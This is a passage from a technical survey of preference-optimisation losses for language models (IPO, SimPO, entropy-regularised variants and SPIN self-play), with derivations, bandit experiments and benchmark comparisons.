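Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so exact optimisation can multiply the odds between two responses by at most $e^{1/\tau}$, even if every label agrees. This limit is about 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.1 at $\tau = 10$. The reward is also well defined without the Bradley-Terry model, because a response has an average win rate even when preferences are cyclic.

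### From the solution to a squared loss

Maximising this objective directly would again require reinforcement learning and an estimate of every win rate. Azar and colleagues avoid both. Let

$$h_\pi(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

This is the gap with the implicit reward equal to the plain log-ratio, with no factor of $\beta$. Dividing the solution for $y$ by the solution for $y'$ removes the normalising constant and shows that the optimal model satisfies

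$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

for every pair. One could therefore train the model by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides, except that the win rates on the right are unknown. A data set contains only a label $I$ for each pair, equal to 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost.

Replacing the right-hand side with $I/\tau$ looks wrong, since for a single pair the two quantities have different averages. Over all pairs, though, the squared losses differ only by a constant. To see why, write $u(y)$ for the log-ratio of $y$, so that $h = u(y) - u(y')$, and $p_y$ for $p(y \succ \mu)$. The model affects the two losses differently only through the cross-terms, and these are equal:

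$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I] = \mathbb{E}[u(y)\,p_y] - \mathbb{E}[u(y')(1-p_{y'})] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(y)(2p_y - 1)\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,(p_y - p_{y'})] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)\,p_y] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[p_y] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(y)(2p_y - 1)\big]$$

The last step uses the fact that the average win rate of responses from $\mu$ against one another is 1/2. The proof works only if both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. S-IPO, the self-play version, uses the same loss but always pairs human text with the model's own, so the proof does not apply to it.

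Each labelled pair now enters the loss in both orders. With the winner first, $I = 1$ and the term is $(h - 1/\tau)^2$. With the loser first, $I = 0$ and the term is $h^2$. Their average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y_w,y_l}\left[\left(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

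Winata and colleagues print it as $(\tau h - \tfrac12)^2$, which is the same loss multiplied by $\tau^2$ and has the same minimum.

### What τ controls

The target gap is $1/(2\tau)$, so a larger $\tau$ means a smaller target and a model closer to the reference. A gap of $1/(2\tau)$ is optimal only if all labels for the pair agree. When $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $p$, the target is $+1/(2\tau)$ for labels that favour $y_1$ and $-1/(2\tau)$ for labels that favour $y_2$. With only two possible responses, the optimal gap is the weighted average of these targets, $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The table gives the resulting probability of $y_1$ in the three-comparison example, with a reference model that gives each response a probability of 0.5.

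| β or τ | DPO, $y_1$ wins 3 of 3 | DPO, 2 of 3 | IPO, 3 of 3 | IPO, 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.841 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.622 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.504 |

IPO penalises a model for preferring the right response too strongly because, in the underlying objective, widening the gap beyond the target increases the KL penalty by more than it increases the average win rate. For example, with unanimous labels and $\tau = 1$, the optimum gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.622. Raising this to 0.9 would increase the average win rate by 0.14 but the KL penalty by 0.34.

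The unanimous column for DPO also shows why the same value means different things for $\beta$ and $\tau$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and $\beta$ scales that gap, whereas $\tau$ sets the gap at which IPO's loss stops falling and starts to rise.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandits, problems with a handful of actions and no prompt. The main tests used three actions, $y_a$, $y_b$ and $y_c$, and a policy computed from three trainable scores. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, drawing nine pairs at a time, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The results barely varied between seeds.

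In one data set, $y_a$ beat both other actions and $y_b$ beat $y_c$, with one comparison per pair. DPO converged to choosing $y_a$ with certainty at every value of $\tau$ tested ($\tau$ here also stands for DPO's $\beta$), while IPO kept a mixture when $\tau$ was large. For a uniform reference, IPO's solution can be calculated exactly. Its three targets are incompatible, because a gap of $1/(2\tau)$ at each step of the ranking would put $y_a$ ahead of $y_c$ by $1/\tau$, twice the target. IPO's least-squares solution is therefore a gap of $1/(3\tau)$ at each step.

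| Loss | $y_a$ | $y_b$ | $y_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| DPO, any value | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In another test, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove the probability of an action that never wins to zero at every $\tau$, while IPO reduced it gradually. They consider this the more common problem in practice, since with many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will never record a win. However, the data set they print for this test can't produce the result, because it contains one win for $y_a$ over $y_b$ and one for $y_b$ over $y_a$, so neither loss affects the score of $y_c$. The claim does hold for an action that has lost a comparison. If $y_c$ also loses once to $y_b$, the DPO optimum gives it zero probability and the IPO optimum at $\tau = 1$ gives it 0.23.

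The last experiment had four actions. Three formed a cycle: $y_1$ beat $y_2$ 99% of the time, $y_2$ beat $y_3$ 75% of the time, and $y_3$ beat $y_1$ 75% of the time. The fourth, $y_4$, beat each of the others 75% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured $y_4$ and DPO favoured $y_1$, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99%. This explanation is doubtful because, if the data compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each action's total number of wins, so DPO ranks actions by average win rate just as IPO does. Counting an action against itself as a tie, $y_4$ averages 69% and $y_1$ 50%, and the policy that exactly minimises either loss favours $y_4$.

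Unequal sampling could also change the order under IPO. If 70% of the responses under comparison were $y_2$ and the other three made up 10% each, the average win rate of $y_1$ would be 79.3%, against 72.5% for $y_4$. The best response under IPO therefore depends on which responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this effect because IPO's closed-form solution separates the role of the sampling distribution from that of the reference model. In online IPO, the model generates the responses being compared. Winata and colleagues note that this makes the method equivalent to one for finding a Nash equilibrium.

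Hu, Kong and colleagues repeated the three-action test with Bradley-Terry preferences, giving the actions strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $\tau = 10^{-5}$, IPO also put all its probability on the strongest action, so a finite target prevents collapse only if it is small enough.

### What the target leaves open

Azar and colleagues say that IPO always regularises towards the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio of two probabilities, not their level. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimum if $\mu$ covers exactly the responses that the reference model can produce, which partly answers this objection. The loss is then a convex quadratic in the responses' scores. Its only flat direction is adding the same number to every score, which leaves the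 probabilities unchanged.

Without full coverage, the minimum is no longer unique. The paper's appendix shows this with an example of three responses, one of which never appears in the comparisons. A preference data set for a language model leaves out nearly every possible response, so the objection still applies in practice.

The fixed target also limits how much IPO can correct. At the optimum for a unanimous pair,

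$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{1}{2\tau}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 units of log-likelihood and $\tau = 0.1$, the model trained with IPO still favours it by 15. Reversing the order would take a $\tau$ below 0.025. The unbounded gap that causes DPO's collapse is in theory an advantage here, because it would eventually reverse any such pair. In practice, training stops too soon for that. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. In the Pythia-2.8B run they show, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched order when validation loss was lowest.

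In the same experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's answers (the win rate) rose together early on. Once the model had moved well away from the reference, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Judged by win rate, a loss that leaves some pairs misranked could therefore be better than one that corrects them all.

Another criticism is that IPO can make the model worse on prompts where the reference model is already good. Hu, Kong and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a loss of this kind can't improve the model on bad prompts without making it worse on good ones. Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ two times out of three and the reference model already gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. IPO raises the probability of $y_1$ to 0.70 at $\tau = 1$ and to 0.91 at $\tau = 0.1$, while DPO raises it to 0.80 at $\beta = 1$. These increases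 are harmful if the model should reproduce the spread of human preferences, but they are an improvement if it should give the most popular answer more often.

### Choosing τ for real text

A language model's log-likelihoods depend on length, which makes $\tau$ hard to transfer between settings. The loss above sums log-likelihoods over all the tokens in a response. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5 for any pair, or 0.25 per token for 20-token responses and 0.025 per token for 200-token responses.

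Some implementations divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. The target of 5 then applies to the average token, so two 200-token responses have a target total separation of 1,000. Matching the summed version at that length would require $\tau = 20$. A poor score for IPO may therefore result from choosing $\tau$ for the other convention. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) defines IPO without length normalisation and writes $\beta$ for $\tau$, which makes it easy to reuse DPO's setting by mistake.

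Azar and colleagues left language-model experiments to future work. Hu, Kong and colleagues later used DPO, IPO and their own method, EXPO, to train Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the preferred responses in the data. EXPO had the highest win rate, but the experiment was a test of EXPO and provides little evidence on whether a finite target helps.

*SimPER* (2025) states that losses of this type need extensive hyperparameter tuning, so a fair comparison has to give each method a similar search. *Pre-DPO* (2025) does this for DPO and SimPO. It tries seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, then tests four learning rates on the two best settings of each. The closest equivalent for IPO is the earlier sweep by Tang and colleagues, in which the squared loss needed a smaller coefficient than most of the others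 but reached about the same best quality. This suggests that the finite target affects which coefficient works best more than it affects the best quality reached.

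## SimPO and the gap without a reference model

DPO and IPO apply different functions to the same log-ratios. SimPO keeps DPO's logistic function but changes the implicit reward to a multiple of the trained model's average log-likelihood per token, so the loss doesn't use a reference model. Meng and colleagues chose this reward because DPO's reward can rank two responses in the opposite order from the model's own likelihoods.

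### A higher reward and a lower likelihood

Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each and the reference model favours the wrong one.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the reference model | −120 | −80 |
| Log-likelihood after DPO | −110 | −95 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +1.0 | −1.5 |

The gap is 2.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08, so further training barely affects this pair. But the model is about 3 million times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one.

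Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ordered correctly, the preferred response still had a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one. SPIN's reward has the same form, so it can produce the same mismatch.

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" treats the mismatch between DPO's reward and average log-likelihood as a flaw, because the model generates text without a reference model. It describes average log-likelihood as roughly the quantity that guides generation. That is accurate for beam search, which keeps several partial responses and ranks them by this average. However, the paper's own tests used random sampling or greedy decoding, and neither compares whole responses. The mismatch is also not an error by DPO's own standard, since even exact optimisation of its objective can leave a preferred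 response with a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one.

### The loss term by term

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(g - \gamma)\big], \qquad g = \beta\,(a_w - a_l), \qquad a_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-likelihoods per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta$ times their difference is the gap $g$. The averages are usually around −1, while summed log-likelihoods have magnitudes in the hundreds, so $\beta$ has to be larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues mostly used $\beta$ values of 2 to 2.5.

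The target margin $\gamma$ shifts the logistic curve to the right. When the gap $g$ equals $\gamma$, the loss is 0.69 and its gradient with respect to $g$ is at half its maximum magnitude. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens further, whereas IPO's loss rises once the gap passes $1/(2\tau)$.

Unlike in DPO, a pair's starting loss in SimPO depends on how the model already ranks the two responses. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the pair above starts with a loss of 1.95. At the likelihoods where DPO's loss was 0.08, SimPO's is still 1.54.

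Leaving out the reference model halves the number of log-likelihoods needed for each pair. In one set-up, this cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. SimPO still doesn't control how high or low the two likelihoods are. Models A and B from the earlier example, which gave the preferred response probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15, also have equal SimPO losses, because both make the preferred response 15 times as likely as the rejected one.

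### Why SimPO uses an average

Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and a rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.0. The model slightly favours the preferred response per token. But the summed log-probabilities are −180 and −50, so the pair is badly misranked under a loss based on sums. If the rejected response's log-probability stayed the same, training would have to lift the preferred average above −0.25 to correct the ranking, raising the typical token probability from about 0.41 to above 0.78.

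If raters prefer the short response instead, a loss based on sums makes the opposite error. The short response already has a sum 130 higher, so the loss has almost no effect, even though the short response has the lower average. The table shows both cases with $\gamma = 1$. The push is $\sigma(\gamma - g)$, the pair's weight in the gradient.

| Reward | Gap if the long response is preferred | Push | Gap if the short response is preferred | Push |
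|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, β = 0.1 | −13 | 1.00 | +13 | 0.000006 |
| Average, β = 2 | +0.2 | 0.69 | −0.2 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues observed the second problem in practice. After training without length normalisation, preferred responses that were shorter than the rejected ones had the lower average log-likelihood. With normalisation, the preferred response had the higher average regardless of the difference in length.

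DPO partly guards against length bias because the reference model's log-likelihood also falls with length, so the log-ratio cancels much of the effect. "SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" reports the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length on held-out data as 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SimPO value was similar to that of the model before preference training.

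### The 2024 experiments

Meng and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two set-ups each. For "Base", they fine-tuned the raw model on UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. For "Instruct", they started from the developers' chat models and built pairs from those models' own answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical ones. In both, GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against those of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives win rates in per cent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

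| Set-up | Benchmark | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 32.1 |
| | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 44.7 |
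| | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 33.8 |

SimPO leads in every row, though its lead over DPO in the last row is well within the error margins. The hyperparameter search also somewhat favoured SimPO, with twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ tried, against three values of $\beta$ for DPO and four of $\tau$ for IPO. With the Llama-3-Instruct pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model, SimPO and DPO tied at 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without length control, but SimPO still led by 53.7% to 48.2% with it.

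*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* tests which parts of the loss matter by removing SimPO's two additions one at a time and by adding each to DPO.

| Loss | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
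| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO with a margin γ | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |

Length normalisation matters most in SimPO, and without it the models produced long, repetitive text. Adding it to DPO brings DPO almost level with SimPO on Mistral-Base, so removing the reference model explains little of the gain there. On Mistral-Instruct, adding it makes DPO worse. According to the SimPO paper, the preferred and rejected responses differ systematically in length in the Mistral-Base data set but not in the Mistral-Instruct one.

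As $\gamma$ increased, the ranking of held-out pairs improved steadily, but the win rate rose and then fell. A larger $\gamma$ also lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses, so the displacement seen with DPO occurs with SimPO too.

The gains in chat came with losses in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3-Instruct's score fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO, 49.8% with DPO and 58.2% with IPO. Halving SimPO's learning rate later prevented most of this loss, but it also reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 44.6%. With Gemma-2-9B, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 72.4% without lowering the mathematics score.

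### How SimPO fared in later comparisons

Other groups have since repeated the comparison on the same kind of data. Zhao, Winata and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass over the data and for three in *RainbowPO* (2024). Sun used the same model and Gemma-2-9B in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate with length control, then without.

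| Source | Training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3, one pass | 38.0 / 37.4 | 48.0 / 41.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3, three passes | 43.7 / 43.9 | 48.4 / 44.6 |
| Sun | Llama-3 | 41.8 / 39.5 | 44.0 / 37.7 |
| Sun | Gemma-2 | 66.9 / 70.4 | 73.1 / 66.1 |

SimPO beats DPO in all four comparisons with length control, but the two methods split them without it. Much of SimPO's advantage therefore comes from shorter answers of similar quality. Additional training helped DPO much more than SimPO.

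Broader tests are less favourable to SimPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each setting, and concluded that every method did about as well as DPO or worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each loss on the same data and averaged eleven benchmarks. DPO scored 63.4 and SimPO 62.4, and the largest difference was on AlpacaEval 2 itself, where DPO led by 36.1 to 28.4. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), still recommends SimPO as the default and states that it consistently outperforms DPO, a claim these results don't support.

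### Entropy in place of a reference model

DPO solves a stated problem, maximising reward with a KL penalty. SimPO came without one, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply it. Their objective replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more responses:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

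The solution is the earlier one without the reference model, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \alpha \log \pi^* + \alpha \log Z(x)$. As in DPO, the $Z(x)$ term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, which leaves $\alpha$ times the difference in their log-likelihoods.

In the earlier example with three responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 1$ gave the responses probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The maximum-entropy optimum at $\alpha = 1$ gives them 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The reference model gave the first response the highest probability, but this no longer affects the optimum.

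This derivation does not produce length normalisation or $\gamma$, and Çağatan and Akgün state that both are practical additions. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha/|y|$ also changes the $Z(x)$ term to $\alpha \log Z(x)/|y|$, which cancels only if the two responses have the same length.

We can avoid this difficulty by reading SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ as length-normalised DPO whose reference model picks every token uniformly at random. The two losses are exactly equal because, with a vocabulary of size $V$, this reference model gives every response an average log-likelihood of $-\log V$, whatever its length, and so the reference terms cancel from the length-normalised gap.

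For $\gamma > 0$, Zhao and colleagues propose a different imaginary reference model, which already ranks every pair correctly by the same amount per token. In support, they found that adding a margin to DPO, which has a real reference model, didn't help. Training with a blend of the real and imaginary reference models scored 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 44.3% for length-normalised DPO, though their separately tuned SimPO reached 48.4%.

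### What happened when the model wrote its own training text

If SimPO corresponds to an entropy bonus, the bonus might also replace the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses throughout training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored the summaries, and the bonus was $-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

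At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which worked well with the KL penalty, every model trained with the entropy bonus soon overoptimised, exploiting the reward model's errors while its summaries got worse. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest improved on its starting point, but did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

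Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to the missing reference model. Suppose the current model gives two summaries the same average log-likelihood of −2, while the reference model gives the first −2 and the second −6. The entropy bonus is $2\beta$ for both. A per-token KL penalty would be zero for the first and $4\beta$ for the second, so it would discourage text that is unlikely under the reference model. The KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference model, but the entropy bonus does not pull it back.

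Two further checks support this explanation. Restricting each update very tightly did not stop the drift in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Reversing the bonus's sign to penalise entropy prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at $10^{-6}$, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. However, the evidence comes from single runs on one task, and the experiment used a reward model in place of the SimPO loss. It is therefore only indirect evidence about S-SimPO, in which the model also writes new text each round but the preferred responses stay fixed.

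With a fixed data set, other factors restrain SimPO. Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL divergence they measured to a small learning rate and varied data. These can fail to restrain it if training goes on too long. *ECHO* (2026) reports that when SimPO updated all the parameters of a base model, 0.7% of outputs were degenerate on a normal training budget and 80% on three times that budget. For DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the figures were 3% and 1%. SimPO stayed stable at the normal budget when it started from Meng and colleagues' own fine-tuned model, so the starting point matters as well as the loss.

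### Choosing β and γ

SimPO's two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are hard to choose separately. A pair gets half the maximum weight when the preferred response's average log-likelihood exceeds the rejected response's by $\gamma/\beta$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight changes around that point. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ varied considerably across the settings that Meng and colleagues selected.

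| Set-up | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio of typical token probabilities at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, emphasise that $\beta$ filters the data. With $\gamma$ set to 0, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 10 reduces the factor scaling a pair's gradient from 0.54 to 0.07 if the model already ranks the pair correctly by 0.5 per token. If the model ranks the pair wrongly by 0.5 per token, the same change increases the factor from 1.5 to 9.9. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues instead that $\gamma$ is more fundamental in determining which samples matter. Since the weight is $\sigma(\gamma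 - g)$ and $g$ contains $\beta$, the effect of each setting depends on the other.

To test the margin $\gamma$, Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs with small and large reward differences. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on the small-difference data, but changed it only from 31.5% to 30.2% on the large-difference data. They conclude that the right margin depends on the data, but they used $\beta = 2$ for the first set and $\beta = 10$ for the second. The margin per token, $\gamma/\beta$, therefore fell from 3 to 0.5 on the first set and from 0.6 to 0.1 on the second, which could explain the contrast by itself.

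Their alternative, ξ-DPO, has a single setting. It replaces the gap with a ratio of the same two averages:

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Any factor $\beta$ would cancel out of $m$, which always lies between −1 and 1. Averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give $m = 0.2$, as do averages of −0.4 and −0.6. The loss is the squared distance from $m$ to a target $\xi$, with almost no gradient once $m$ exceeds the target. This last feature is essential because, without it, the loss pulls wide gaps back, as IPO's does. Removing it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.5% to 21.7%.

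Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ to a high percentile of $m$, computed with the starting model over every training pair. They use the 95th percentile for pairs labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for pairs from a weaker one. Their method's length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 2 to 3 points above SimPO's on all four models.

| Model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
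| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2 | 35.9 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled | 51.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 75.4 |

Moving the percentile within a narrow range, such as from 95 to 90, lowered the score by about one point or less. The user still has to decide which of the two kinds of data they have. ξ-DPO also has no reference model, so it doesn't supply the restoring effect that the entropy bonus lacked.

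### What open training recipes use

Developers of open models have mostly kept DPO and borrowed SimPO's length normalisation. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and adopted length-normalised DPO because it performed best overall. The institute's OLMo 2 1B model (2025) was trained with the same loss, with $\beta = 5$, on 378,301 pairs, according to *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026). For a response of 500 tokens, this setting corresponds to $\beta = 0.01$ in ordinary DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows the Tulu 3 recommendation in its comparison of preference data sets.

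*Olmo 3* (2025) also uses DPO, on pairs that each contain a strong model's answer and a deliberately worse one. Further supervised fine-tuning on the strong answers alone had made the model worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between the two answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applies DPO to the same kind of pairs.

Length normalisation isn't universal either. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies DPO on summed log-probabilities with $\beta = 0.5$, for sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. At that length, an average change of 0.001 in log-probability per token shifts the implicit reward by 32.

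## How self-play sets human text against the model's own

DPO, IPO and SimPO start from pairs of answers that a person, a ranking model or the designer of a data set has labelled. SPIN, the self-play method of Chen and colleagues, needs only human-written data, because it trains the model to distinguish its own answers from the human ones.

### The two players

Chen and colleagues present the method as a game. The *main player* is a scoring function $f(x,y)$ trained to give high scores to responses from the data and low scores to responses from the current model, $\pi_t$. The *opponent* is a language model trained to write responses that score highly.

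The simplest objective for the main player is the difference between the two average scores:

$$\max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big]$$

This has no maximum, because doubling every score doubles the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore put the difference through a decreasing convex function $\ell$ and minimise the result:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

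They chose the logistic curve because it flattens as the difference grows, which discourages extreme scores.

Given a trained $f$, the opponent maximises its expected score minus a charge for moving away from the previous opponent:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the KL-penalised problem from the first section, with $f$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Its solution is therefore

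$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$$

For an arbitrary $f$, there may be no setting of the network's parameters that gives $\hat\pi$. Chen and colleagues get around this by restricting the main player to scoring functions of one form:

$$f_\theta(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

The classifier is now a language model. Substituting it into the solution gives $\hat\pi \propto \pi_t \cdot (\pi_\theta/\pi_t) = \pi_\theta$. The old model cancels, and no normalising constant is needed because the probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ already sum to 1. The opponent's best reply is a copy of the model that has just learned to classify, so the opponent needs no training of its own.

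The restriction loses no generality if the network is flexible enough. Any scoring function $f$ has a best reply $\hat\pi$, and $\lambda \log(\hat\pi/\pi_t)$ differs from $f$ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO.

### The loss and the loop

Putting the restricted scoring function into the main player's objective gives the SPIN loss:

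$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

One round then consists of four steps:

1. Sample a response $y'$ from $\pi_t$ for every prompt in the data.
2. Pair it with the data-set response $y$, which counts as preferred.
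3. Train the model on these pairs, starting from $\pi_t$ and keeping a frozen copy of $\pi_t$ as the reference.
4. Call the result $\pi_{t+1}$ and use it as both the generator and the reference in the next round.

Wang and colleagues misprint SPIN's loss in *SPACE* as $\ell$ of the first log-ratio minus $\ell$ of the second. With the logistic curve, that expression falls without limit as the model's own response becomes less likely, so it has no minimum. It also changes when both log-ratios rise by the same amount, so it doesn't depend only on the gap between them. Some of SPIN's inventors later restated the loss in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), with both log-ratios inside a single $\ell$, as above.

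### What changes from DPO on preference data

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes each round of SPIN as DPO with the previous round's model as the reference, and Zeng and colleagues describe it as DPO on a synthetic preference data set. They are right for a single round with the logistic curve, where the two formulas are identical once $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$. Chen and colleagues call SPIN and DPO fundamentally different and point out that SPIN also allows other curves, such as the hinge, but so does the general family of preference losses that Tang and colleagues describe. SPIN and DPO do differ in where the pairs and the reference model come from.

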